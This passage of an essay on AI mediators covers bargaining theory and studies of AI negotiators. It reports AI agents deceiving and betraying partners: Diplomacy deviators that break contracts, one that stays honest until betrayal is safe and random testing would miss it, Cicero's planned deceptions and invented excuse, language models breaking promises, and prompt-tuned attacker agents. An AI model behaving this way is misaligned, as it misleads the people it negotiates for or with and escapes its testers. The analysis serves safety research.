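Finding an equilibrium does require a model of the conflict, because the mediator has to work out each party's best response to the other. That is easy here, since each party has one action that is best whatever the other does. In a larger conflict, the best action usually depends on what the other side does. There may also be several equilibria, and the mediator would have to judge which one the parties would reach. Even so, the calculation assumes that each party pursues only its own interests, and any harm to the other is a side effect.

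To compute the threat solution, the mediator has to look for ways each side can harm the other. It runs a minimax search, much as a chess program does. For each action open to A, it finds the reply that leaves A furthest behind B, and then it picks the action for which that reply does the least damage. Here it picks pressing for A, because pressing lowers B's payoff by 3, although it always lowers A's by 1. This is adversarial search, and it works out how A should fight B even though the mediator uses the result only to find a fair deal.

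Still, planning a fight well is a narrower skill than outmanoeuvring people. A minimax search assumes that B will play well, so it doesn't look for B's particular weaknesses, such as signing contracts without reading them.

The threat solution also makes the strong assumption that the parties can bind themselves to their threats. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the game theorist Eric van Damme explains that the players in Nash's model commit themselves to threats before they bargain, and an umpire enforces those commitments. Nash saw that this was essential, because a party usually doesn't want to carry out its threat for its own sake. In the example, A would rather wait once talks had failed, so B has no reason to fear A's threat unless something binds A to it. Without a binding commitment, the equilibrium deal of (4.5, 5.5) is the better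 prediction of what the parties will agree to.

### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai (2011) turn the threat solution into a formula in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. They show that when two parties know each other's payoffs and can pay each other, several solutions that game theorists had proposed since the 1950s give the same answer. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

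The formula splits any such game into two parts that add up to the original payoffs. If the parties' payoffs in some cell are u and v, the cooperative part gives each of them (u + v)/2, and the competitive part gives one (u − v)/2 and the other (v − u)/2. The coco value is the best result in the cooperative part plus the minimax result in the competitive part. For A and B, the best total is 10, which gives each of them 5. The competitive part is half the difference game above, so its value is 0.5, and the deal is again (5.5, 4.5).

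In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, where people buy 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they buy 100. Vendor 1 earns $1 per hot dog and Vendor 2 earns $2. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally. They earn the most together, $240, when Vendor 1 goes to the airport and Vendor 2 to the beach. The cooperative part splits this equally, giving each $120. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where Vendor 1 would earn $50 and Vendor 2 would earn $100. Half of that difference, $25, is taken from Vendor 1's share and added to Vendor 2's, so the fair result is $95 for Vendor 1 and $145 for Vendor 2. Vendor 1 earns only $40 at the airport, so Vendor 2 pays Vendor 1 the other $55.

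Working out this conflict reveals nothing sinister, since each vendor would go to the beach anyway out of self-interest. In other games, the competitive part is closer to extortion. Kalai and Kalai give an example in which Player 1 can choose between an outcome that gives both players 2 and one that gives 2 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2. The coco value is (3, 1), so Player 2 pays 1 to avoid the harm. If the harmful option would hurt Player 1 more than Player 2, the value is (2, 2). A threat therefore improves a player's share only if it would hurt the other side more than the side making it, as A's does.

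*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) shows that computing the coco value of a two-player game with many steps takes two independent calculations, one to find the best joint plan and one to solve the zero-sum game. Both use value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated worth of each situation from the worth of the situations that could follow it. A mediator built this way contains a complete planner for putting A as far ahead of B as possible, which anyone with access to the code could run separately. For this objective, the strong claim that a good mediator already has the adversary's skill is close to true by construction, at least for open conflict between parties who play well.

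Real conflicts would also be harder to solve than these examples. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), a shorter paper by the same researchers, notes that the minimax value is inappropriate even for some zero-sum games, such as chess, because nobody can compute it. A lawsuit or a war is no simpler than chess. The mediator might find the best joint project easily and then put most of its effort into working out how a fight would go, even though it is meant to prevent that fight.

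### What happens when the mediator ignores threats

Kalai and Kalai defend counting threats with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn that one of them has to water. The one who waters it gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both water it or neither does, both get 0. When both can water, the fair result is (3, 3), with the neighbour who doesn't water paying the other 2. If Neighbour 2's sprinkler breaks, Neighbour 1 will water the lawn alone, because 1 is better than nothing, so equilibrium play gives (1, 5). If the mediator used (1, 5) as the fallback, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value stays at (3, 3), because giving up an option never raises a party's coco value.

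A can use the same trick against a mediator that relies on equilibrium play. Suppose A signs a contract that forces it to sue rather than wait if talks fail. B's best response is still to press, so the equilibrium fallbacks become −1 and −2. A's share rises from 4.5 to 5.5, the same as under the threat solution. The mediator has avoided the minimax search, but A now has a reason to do it or to hire an AI adviser to do it.

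The status quo is harder to manipulate during the talks, but the parties can change it beforehand. If B starts pressing before the mediator arrives, the fallbacks are 0 and 1, and B gets 5.5 instead of 4. The mediator could use the situation on a date before the dispute began, though the parties may then argue over which date to use.

If the mediator makes (6, 4) its one final offer, B should accept, even knowing that another rule would give it more. No cell of the payoff table gives A more than 2 or B more than 1, so both parties prefer this deal to every possible outcome of the fight. The mediator can check this from each party's best case, without predicting what either would do. But if B could get 5 by pressing while A waits, the check would fail, and the mediator would have to work out the fight to find out whether B could really expect that much. Ignoring the conflict therefore seems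 safe when a deal is worth much more than victory, but riskier when a party might win a lot.

### The best lie to tell a mediator

Even with fixed fallbacks, the mediator may have to ask the parties what those fallbacks are. If A claims a fallback of 4 when it is really 2, a mediator that believes the claim proposes (10 + 4 − 0)/2 = 7 for A instead of 6, so A gains 1 at B's expense by lying.

A party's misreport regret is the most it could gain by misstating its preferences to the mediator. If A knows that B will honestly report a fallback of 0, A can claim a fallback of 9.8 and get 9.9. A's regret is almost 4, and 4 is all that B would have gained from the honest deal. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* argues that every bargaining rule has this weakness when a liar knows an honest party's preferences. The rule would choose each possible deal for some pair of parties, so the liar only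 has to pick a deal and pretend to be a party that would get it.

One way to make lying pointless, which the post mentions, is to let a randomly chosen party decide everything. But this wastes some of the possible gains. In the brand-name example, A would take everything if chosen, giving a total of 11, and B would do the same, giving a total of 14. The average is 12.5, compared with 14 when the brand always goes to B.

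A liar gains less when they don't know the other side's fallback. Suppose A knows only that B's fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, and B reports it honestly. If A is honest too, they always reach a deal, and A gains 2 on average. A's best lie is to claim a fallback of about 4.67, which raises its average gain to 2.67. Secrecy cuts A's regret from almost 4 to about 0.67, so an information barrier also helps protect a cooperative objective from liars. However, the lie makes a third of the deals fail, because the reported fallbacks add up to more than 10.

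### Pretending not to mind risk

A party can also misstate its attitude to risk. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, B values each unit of money equally, and A's utility from getting x of the 10 units is √x, so each extra unit matters less to A than the one before. The Nash product is √x(10 − x), which is largest when x is about 3.33. A gets a third of the money because it is more worried about ending up with nothing. If A pretends to value every unit equally, the product becomes x(10 − x), and A gets 5.

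*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies what happens when both parties can misrepresent their preferences. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarizes the result. If the mediator knows which outcomes each party prefers but not how averse each party is to risk, each does best by claiming the least risk aversion the mediator will believe, whatever the other claims. When they are dividing a single good, both claim to be indifferent to risk, and they split it equally.

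This helps a mediator that wants to avoid adversarial search. The best lie doesn't depend on the other party, so nobody has to model an opponent to find it. The mediator can treat everyone as indifferent to risk, as in the split of 10. It then can't adjust for real differences in attitudes to risk, but that adjustment would only have taken money from the more risk-averse party.

With several goods, the parties can also lie about which ones they want, and no lie is best against every opponent. Kıbrıs warns that the resulting deals may waste value that the parties could have shared. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analysed the case in which two people divide several goods and each may submit a false utility function. According to Kıbrıs, some of the equilibria are better, giving the same result as a market in which each person starts with half of everything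 and they trade at fixed prices. But the mediator can't count on the parties reaching one of those equilibria.

### Why no rule gets every deal

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a rule can remove the reason to lie only by giving something up. Kalai and Kalai illustrate the theorem with a manufacturer, who alone knows what an item costs to make, and a distributor, who alone knows what it will sell for.

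Suppose the item costs the manufacturer 40 to make and the distributor will sell it for 60. One rule that makes it safe for both sides to report these figures honestly is to pay the manufacturer the 60 that the distributor reports and charge the distributor the 40 that the manufacturer reports. Each side's report affects whether the deal goes ahead but not the price that side faces, so lying can't improve the price. But the rule pays out 20 more than it takes in, which is the whole gain from the deal, and someone else has to supply that 20.

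The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no cleverer rule avoids such costs in general. When each side's value is private and nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile, a rule can't meet all four of these conditions:

- Every worthwhile deal goes ahead.
- Neither party can expect to gain by lying if the other is honest.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- The rule needs no money from outside.

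The same problem arises for A and B if both fallbacks are private. Suppose each fallback is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the mediator applies Nash's rule to whatever the parties claim. In one equilibrium, each party claims two thirds of its true fallback plus 2.5. A claims 3.83 instead of 2 and B claims 2.5 instead of 0, so the mediator proposes about (5.67, 4.33), close to the honest deal. But when the true fallbacks add up to more than 7.5, the claims add up to more than 10, and no deal seems possible. Only 56% of the worthwhile deals go ahead, though these include the most valuable ones and yield 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for fallbacks spread evenly like this, no rule meeting the last three conditions can achieve a larger share of the gains.

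The mediator could also exaggerate on the parties' behalf by asking for their true fallbacks, adjusting them with the same formula, and proposing the same deals. Neither party could then gain by lying if the other were honest. But the mediator must refuse to propose anything when the true fallbacks add up to more than 7.5, even if it knows that a deal would help both parties. The peace mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has to abandon some disputes for much the same reason.

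One way round the theorem is to bring in outside money. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports an experiment in which a large enough bonus for settling made honesty the best strategy whatever the other side did, but people still shaded their bids. Another way is to check the facts afterwards. If the manufacturer and distributor agree to split the profit equally, and both can later verify the cost and the revenue, each gets 10 in the example and neither has a reason to hide a good deal. Kalai and Kalai admit that this is a severe restriction. Nobody can check, for example, how much B wanted the brand name.

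When information is private, negotiators also benefit from modelling their counterparts well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. The players were people, language models or programs that kept track of what the others might value and chose the offers with the best expected profit. Groups of these programs gained the most, although their members often rejected each other's offers. In the simplest version of the game, they achieved 74% of the best possible total. That total was calculated as if everyone's values were known, so private information may explain part of the shortfall, but so may the limit of nine turns.

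### RegretNet

With two parties and one sum of money, a designer can work out the best lies with algebra. When there are more parties or more things to divide, a computer can search for the lies instead. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, does this while it designs an auction. A neural network takes the bidders' reported values and decides who gets what and how much each bidder pays. Training repeats these steps:

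1. The program draws a sample of imaginary bidders with known true values.
2. For each bidder, it starts from some false report and adjusts it step by step to raise the bidder's true payoff, while the other bidders' reports stay the same.
3. It records how much the best lie it has found gains over honesty, which is its estimate of the bidder's misreport regret.
4. It adjusts the network to increase the seller's revenue and reduce the regret, and makes the penalty for regret heavier if regret persists.

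To train a mediator this way, a designer would replace the seller's revenue with a cooperative objective. Suppose the mediator's rule gives A a share of 5 + k(a − b)/2, where a and b are the fallbacks the parties claim and k is a number that training can change. When k is 1, this is Nash's rule, and A gains half a unit for each unit by which it overstates its fallback, as long as the deal still goes through. A smaller k makes lying less profitable, so the penalty pushes k down. If k reaches 0, the mediator always proposes (5, 5) and neither party has a reason to lie.

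But parties with fallbacks of 6 and 3 again get no deal. If fallbacks are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the fixed proposal misses half of the worthwhile deals and captures 75% of the possible gains. Nash's rule captured 84% even with both parties lying. Removing every reason to lie may therefore lose more of the gains than the lies do, at least if the parties can find the equilibrium.

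RegretNet's search for lies is adversarial, but it targets the rule rather than a person, and it takes place during training with imaginary parties. The finished network only turns reports into outcomes, so it doesn't have to search for anyone's weaknesses when real parties use it. The training program is more dangerous, because someone could use it to find the best lie to tell another mediator. The protection is also incomplete, because the search may miss a good lie, the remaining regret is usually small but not zero, and real parties may differ from the imaginary ones.

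### An attack on a mediated market

Besides misreporting, parties can undermine a mediator by cheating on a trade. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 AI agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing.

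The researchers compared communication alone with seven arrangements for preventing cheating, including mediation, contracts, reputation scores and fines. Under mediation, the agents voted on the mediator's rules at the start and could then delegate trades to it. If both sides delegated a trade, neither could cheat. The researchers ran each arrangement for 200 rounds and gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 units of utility under mediation, the highest of the eight results, compared with 1,209 under communication alone.

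They then tried to break the mediated market by replacing the simple cheats with language models whose instructions they rewrote five times. The sixth version was the strongest attack and cut the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, to 1,350. The attackers sent honest agents private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also made hundreds of tempting offers they never meant to honour. In the first 50 rounds after the attackers arrived, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than they had when facing the simple cheats.

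The market never collapsed, but the evidence is limited. The 13.3% is measured against simpler cheats, not against a market free of attackers. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and the first version of the attack raised honest agents' utility by 14%, so a change of this size could be largely chance. Testing six handwritten versions is also a much less thorough search than RegretNet's, so a better attack may exist.

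The mediator in this market completed trades by a fixed rule and did no planning, so the study gives some support to the idea that a mediator can withstand attackers without modelling them. The study doesn't test a mediator that chooses a deal from reported preferences, because agents negotiated their own terms. The attack worked mainly by making honest agents distrust each other, so that fewer trades took place.

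### Which cooperative objectives avoid adversarial search

A mediator doesn't have to plan the conflict if it maximizes total welfare or uses the Nash product with fixed fallbacks. Maximizing total welfare identifies the best joint project but doesn't determine how to divide the proceeds. The Nash product also determines the division, provided that the mediator has reliable fallbacks.

Whether fixed fallbacks make the deal less fair depends on what kind of threat the mediator ignores. If A's only threat is to damage its own business in order to damage B's more, ignoring it seems fairer than giving A a better deal because of it. But if A would sue because B owes it money, the status quo favours B, and a mediator that ignores the lawsuit leaves A without part of what it could rightfully claim. A sensible compromise might be to count what a court would award and ignore other threats. The mediator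 would still have to predict the outcome of a legal case, but it wouldn't have to look for the most damaging thing each side could do.

Using equilibrium play is a less attractive compromise because it requires a model of how the parties would fight and rewards a party for restricting its own options. The coco value removes that reward, but it requires a minimax search. The coco value makes most sense when the parties can bind themselves to threats and would reject any deal that ignored those threats, as hostile states might.

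Designers can do more about lies than about threats. They can search for lies in advance, using hypothetical parties, and then give the mediator only the finished rule. But the best threat depends on what A and B in particular could do to each other, so a mediator that takes threats into account has to look for them in the dispute it is trying to settle.

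## How much must change to turn a cooperative planner against its partners?

A mediator that works out each side's best threats already contains a planner for conflict, though someone would still have to direct it against the parties. This can take little work. In DeepMind's 2022 Diplomacy experiments, Kramár and colleagues built agents that made deals and kept them, then, without retraining anything, produced agents that broke the same deals.

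### How the honest negotiators made deals

In Diplomacy, players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control most of its supply centres, the provinces that count towards winning. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. One player's unit can support another's, so two players who coordinate can take provinces that neither could take alone.

The agents' two neural networks, which predict moves and estimate each player's chance of winning, came from earlier research on Diplomacy without communication. The researchers did not train either network further, but wrote negotiating procedures that used their predictions.

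Suppose an agent playing Red considers a deal with Green. In the more detailed of the two procedures, the agent did the following:

1. It drew many possible moves for Red and Green from the move-predicting network and kept the most promising. In ranking them, it gave some weight to Green's chance of winning, but less than to Red's.
2. It combined these moves into candidate contracts.
3. It estimated the fallbacks by simulating the turn with both players making their best selfish moves.
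4. It proposed the contract with the largest Nash product.

If Red and Green each have a 14% chance of winning without a deal, a contract that raises their chances to 18% and 17% scores 4 × 3 = 12, the product of their gains in percentage points. One that raises them to 21% and 15% scores 7 × 1 = 7. Red therefore proposes the first contract, although the second would help Red more.

Green could sign with Blue instead of Red, so the agent simulated rounds of bargaining among all seven players and adjusted each player's fallback towards what it could get from its best alternative partner. If Blue can offer Green a 16% chance of winning, Green's gain from Red's first contract falls from 3 to 1, and the second contract would leave Green worse off. The simulation assumed that all players pursue their own chances of winning, so the agent didn't have to search for threats.

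Unlike a neutral mediator, these agents were trying to win. They used the Nash product because each player could accept only one contract per turn, so Green would probably sign with someone else if Red asked for too much. An agent with several possible partners chose the one whose best contract most favoured the agent.

These detailed contracts, when binding, produced the 2.49-fold advantage over silent agents. A simpler procedure, which let two players agree only not to attack each other, gave an advantage of up to 56%. Both advantages were largest when most of the other players could negotiate too.

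### Breaking the deals

Diplomacy's rules don't bind anyone to an agreement, so Kramár and colleagues next built agents that could break their contracts. At first, the most effective was the Conditional Deviator. It negotiates and signs contracts exactly as the honest agent does. When choosing a move, it also considers ones that violate the contract. It simulates each on the assumption that its partner will honor the contract, then plays whichever move gives it the best chance of winning.

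Suppose Red's contract sends Green's army west, which leaves one of Green's supply centres undefended. Red has an 18% chance of winning if it keeps the deal, and 23% if it takes that centre while Green keeps its promise. The honest agent never considers the attack, but the Conditional Deviator does and carries it out.

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators. The networks and the method of simulation were the same for both.

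The researchers turned an honest agent into the deviator by removing a limit on which moves it could consider. They didn't have to change the outer score, though that can be the only difference between cooperative and adversarial planning. The honest agents already chose moves by their own chance of winning whenever a contract left them a choice. Under a non-attack pact, for instance, an honest agent assumes, as the deviator does, that its partner will keep the pact. It then looks for the move that helps itself most among those that respect the pact, while the deviator also considers moves that break it.

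The deviator still uses the Nash product to choose contracts, so it would look fair to anyone who inspected only its proposals. This is a problem for designers who would rely on the Nash product alone, because a cooperative score in one part of a system gives little protection if another part chooses actions selfishly.

The contract also gives the deviator information. Before signing, Red has to guess where Green's army will go, but afterwards it can predict this very well because honest agents always do what they signed. An information barrier couldn't keep Green's plans from Red, since the two players can't coordinate unless each knows what the other will do.

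Kramár and colleagues also tested a Simple Deviator, which signs contracts and then chooses its moves as if it hadn't. It makes no use of what its partner promised, yet it won significantly more often than the honest agents. Some of the advantage of cheating therefore comes from ignoring a contract that the partner keeps, and requires no skill at exploiting the partner's promises.

The experiment shows that someone with access to the code can easily convert such a planner. It is weaker evidence that any good mediator has the full skill of an adversary. The networks had learned to win a competitive game before anyone added the negotiating procedures, so we would expect them to have that skill already. The researchers also didn't train an agent from the start to break deals, so we can't tell how close the converted agents came to betraying their partners as effectively as possible.

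### Punishing the deviators

In the simplest defence, agents called Binary Negotiators spent the rest of the game ignoring any agent that had broken a contract with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups the Binary Negotiators won more often than the deviators.

Sanctioning Agents went further and tried to make the offender lose. After a betrayal, such an agent maximizes V₁ − αV₂, where V₁ is its own chance of winning, V₂ is the offender's, and α is the weight it gives to punishment. With α at 0, it behaves like an honest negotiator that doesn't punish anyone. With a very large α, it would give up its own chance of winning to stop the offender. The researchers set α to 1.

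Suppose Red has taken Green's supply centre. If Green rebuilds, it will have a 13% chance of winning and Red will have 23%. If Green counterattacks, it will have 11% and Red will have 15%. An ordinary agent rebuilds because that gives it the higher chance of winning. A Sanctioning Agent subtracts Red's chance from its own, which gives −10 for rebuilding and −4 for counterattacking, so it counterattacks.

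When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. The defence also had no downside among honest players, because Sanctioning Agents keep their own contracts and behave like ordinary negotiators until someone cheats them.

The punishment is a form of adversarial search, and it required almost no new mechanisms. An agent already has to estimate its partner's chance of winning, as well as its own, to calculate a Nash product. It gives the partner's chance a positive weight when it looks for contracts and a negative weight when it punishes. This is the clearest case in the study of a change in the score turning a planner against a former partner, and the researchers made that change to protect cooperation.

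### A deviator that waits

The Conditional Deviator did badly against Sanctioning Agents partly because it cheated whenever it expected even a slight gain, so they turned against it early. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which behaves honestly until it has a good opportunity to cheat.

The agent tracks how much breaking a contract would immediately raise its chance of winning and how much it stands to lose from retaliation. The potential loss is low when none of its partners is strong, or when one partner is so far ahead of the other players that it would probably attack anyway. When the gain rises above one threshold while the potential loss is below another, the agent switches to the Conditional Deviator's behaviour. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, to find those that won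 most often.

The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts. It won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. If every game had one winner, that would mean winning about 14.5% of games, against 14.3% for each opponent. With the more detailed contracts, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often.

In the games where the agent cheated, it waited until turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns. It won 53.1% of them, although it was probably in a strong position before it cheated. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

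Winning is the only objective of both the Learned Deviator and the Conditional Deviator, but the Learned Deviator became almost entirely honest because its opponents punished dishonesty. This is encouraging for designers who can't be sure of an AI's objective, since they may be able to make good behaviour advantageous to the AI even if its objective is selfish.

However, testers can miss the betrayals that matter most when an agent is usually honest. A tester who checked 100 of the Learned Deviator's contracts at random would have about an 82% chance of finding no breach. The tester would do better to check situations where the agent would gain from cheating and nobody can retaliate, since the agent waits for these.

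Punishment also worked in this game because the victim could see the offence. All moves in Diplomacy become public at the end of the turn, so an agent can compare its partner's move with the contract. Outside the game, a party that signs a contract with a hidden fee may never notice the fee. Even if it does, the two sides may never deal with each other again, as after the sale of a house, so the victim has little chance to retaliate, like a player in the last turns of a game. A mediation company that handles thousands of disputes has more to lose from cheating, at least if its clients can compare their experiences.

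Agents also have to keep punishing cheats even when it hurts their own chances. Green gave up two percentage points of its own chance to hurt Red, and an agent that could revise its strategy might decide that this wasn't worth it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing cheats or begin to cheat themselves. The researchers suggest that further mechanisms might be needed, such as repeated games, reputations or something like a court.

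### Cicero's honest messages

The DeepMind agents exchanged formal contracts, but a mediator has to talk to people. Cicero, an AI system Meta introduced the same year, played Diplomacy in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues tried to make it honest by tying what it wrote to what it planned to do (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

Cicero's strategy component predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then looked for the best response. For the current turn, it gave a language model the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it sought from another player. The language model then wrote that player a message to fit those moves. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, for example, it might ask Austria for support.

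Cicero's strategy was still designed to win. Cicero asked for the move most valuable to itself among those the recipient seemed likely to accept. A filter also removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected result. If Cicero planned to attack England, an honest message could warn England, so the filter might discard it. Cicero could thus avoid lying by withholding its plan, but England would be no better prepared.

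The link between Cicero's words and its plans was also short-lived. Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and no rule required it to keep earlier promises. When it chose its final move, it gave only a little weight to how well the move fitted the conversation. Messages could refer to later turns, but the moves for those turns came from a model that imitated human players, not from Cicero's own planner.

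Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people who didn't know they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful", though they acknowledged that some messages contradicted its plans. Meta AI's website presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that there was a good strategic reason for it not to lie. If so, its honesty was useful for winning, which is a less stable basis for trust than a rule it would follow even when lying would improve its chances.

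Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute that Cicero was honest. In one game transcript, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero hadn't merely changed its mind, since the plan with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

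In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often such things happened. They ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero, and used software to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made.

| | Messages from Cicero to people | Messages between people |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a commitment that the sender then broke | 0.76% | 1.5% |
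| Recipient thought the message was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. They knew an AI was playing, which may have made them more suspicious. The measurements are rough, because the software was right about only half of the broken commitments it flagged, and it couldn't detect a false promise of alliance or a lie about a girlfriend.

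Park and colleagues show that the design didn't prevent planned deception, which is compatible with Wongkamjan and colleagues' finding that outright breaches were rare. As with the Learned Deviator, a low average rate of breaches does little to help a player who loses a supply centre to one. A rule that ties each message to the sender's current plan seems too weak for a mediator, because the plan may change before anyone acts on the message.

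Cicero's skill with words doesn't seem to explain its success. It won 20 of the 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people to adopt a move they hadn't planned succeeded, compared with 21.1% for human players. When copies of Cicero played each other, the best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Most of Cicero's advantage came from its choice of moves, and its designers had left it free to choose moves that would help it win.

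### Language models in Diplomacy

Recent language models can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had four of them play France in eight games each and used another language model to check whether they kept their promises. The share of promises broken ranged, on average, from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of another player's way, but about 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units.

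Some of the betrayals that Duffy and colleagues count were probably mistakes. Their count includes failures to act, and they report that general-purpose models often write invalid support orders. A model that promises support and then writes an invalid order looks the same as one that deliberately withholds it.

Earlier in 2025, *SPIN-Bench* found more innocent behavior. The models' messages almost always matched their stated aims, and OpenAI's o1 played worse when it had to negotiate. This doesn't contradict the later result, because a model can describe its aims accurately and still fail to keep a particular promise.

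To tell a planned betrayal from a mistake, researchers need to know what the model intended. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models state a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six simpler games. In the conditions with the most deception, the models' private plans showed that they already intended to break more than 90% of the announcements they went on to break. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

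Changing the game was enough to turn these models against their partners, without altering the models themselves. Testing a mediator in one kind of dispute and then using it in another is therefore risky. Shi and colleagues also found that some models treat announcements as binding while others treat them as empty talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, much as honest negotiators lost to deviators.

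Instructions can change a model's behaviour as well. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to demand attacks and discourage defensive moves, and a small model that had won three of ten games as France then won nine of ten. They didn't report whether it also broke more promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Noh and Chang that changing the personality in a model's prompt can shift its negotiating from cooperative to adversarial.

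Models have improved since most of these experiments. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes current models playing Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team has to mislead everyone else. The models now coordinate elaborate bluffs with their teammates, though Patel still sees limits in their long-term strategy. A mediator built on such a model would have some ability to conspire, even if its designers didn't want it to.

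### A reversed sign at OpenAI

Further training can also weaken restrictions a model learned in earlier training. In one case at OpenAI, a programming error reversed what training rewarded.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt to train language models on human judgements. The researchers trained an approval model on people's comparisons of texts, then used its predictions as the reward for training the language model. They kept the text natural by adding a penalty for writing that differed too much from the original model's.

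In one experiment, researchers were training a model to continue a text in a positive tone. While reorganizing the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would like least. Such an error would usually have produced gibberish, which is easy to recognize and fairly harmless. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote fluently while optimizing for the lowest ratings.

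The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the text it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a wrong sign can cause the same kind of failure. The approval model had to learn what people disliked so that it could steer the language model away from it, but the error made it steer the language model towards it instead. Unlike the Diplomacy deviators, the language model needed more training before its behaviour changed, but it needed no new information about people and no new goal from its designers.

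The paper suggests giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to halt the production line. That would help when the output is obviously bad, as it would be from a mediator with its whole Nash product reversed. But suppose a mediator is meant to add the parties' gains and has the wrong sign only on B's. In the split of 10, it would look for the deal that puts A furthest ahead of B and propose (9.9, 0.1). B would still accept, so the deal could go through without anyone noticing the error.

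## Does training on a cooperative reward leave the adversarial skill out?

Neither the Diplomacy agents nor OpenAI's text model had learned only to cooperate. If designers reward a mediator for shared gains from the start, it might never learn to outmanoeuvre anyone, and an operator who later changed its score would get a clumsy adversary. Researchers could test this by training the same model on the same game under different rewards.

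### One negotiation game, three rewards

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. After exchanging messages, each privately submits a list of the items it will take, and if the lists don't fit together, both score nothing.

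A player's reward is X + λY, where X is its own points and Y is its partner's. The game is cooperative when λ is 1, semi-competitive when λ is 0 and strictly competitive when λ is −1. Suppose the model and its partner are dividing three books, three hats and a ball. A book is worth 1 point to the model and 2 to its partner, a hat is worth 2 to the model and 1 to its partner, and the ball is worth 1 to each. If the model takes the hats and the ball, it gets 7 points and its partner gets 6. If it also takes a book, it gets 8 and its partner gets 4. The cooperative reward is higher for the first deal, at 13 against 12. The semi-competitive reward is higher for the second, at 8 against 7, and so is the strictly competitive reward, at 4 against 1.

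Under each reward, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself. The researchers trained it to imitate the dialogues that scored above average, then repeated the process up to ten times. They also paid people to play with the cooperative and semi-competitive models.

| Reward | Average score with people before training | Best average after training | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
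| Cooperative | 4.6 | 11.6 | 19 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.8 | 4.9 | 10 |

The cooperative score adds both players' points, so 11.6 means about 5.8 each. Strictly competitive training failed. The model learned to list the items its partner should get instead of its own, which works only if the partner makes the same mistake. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of its games ended without a deal.

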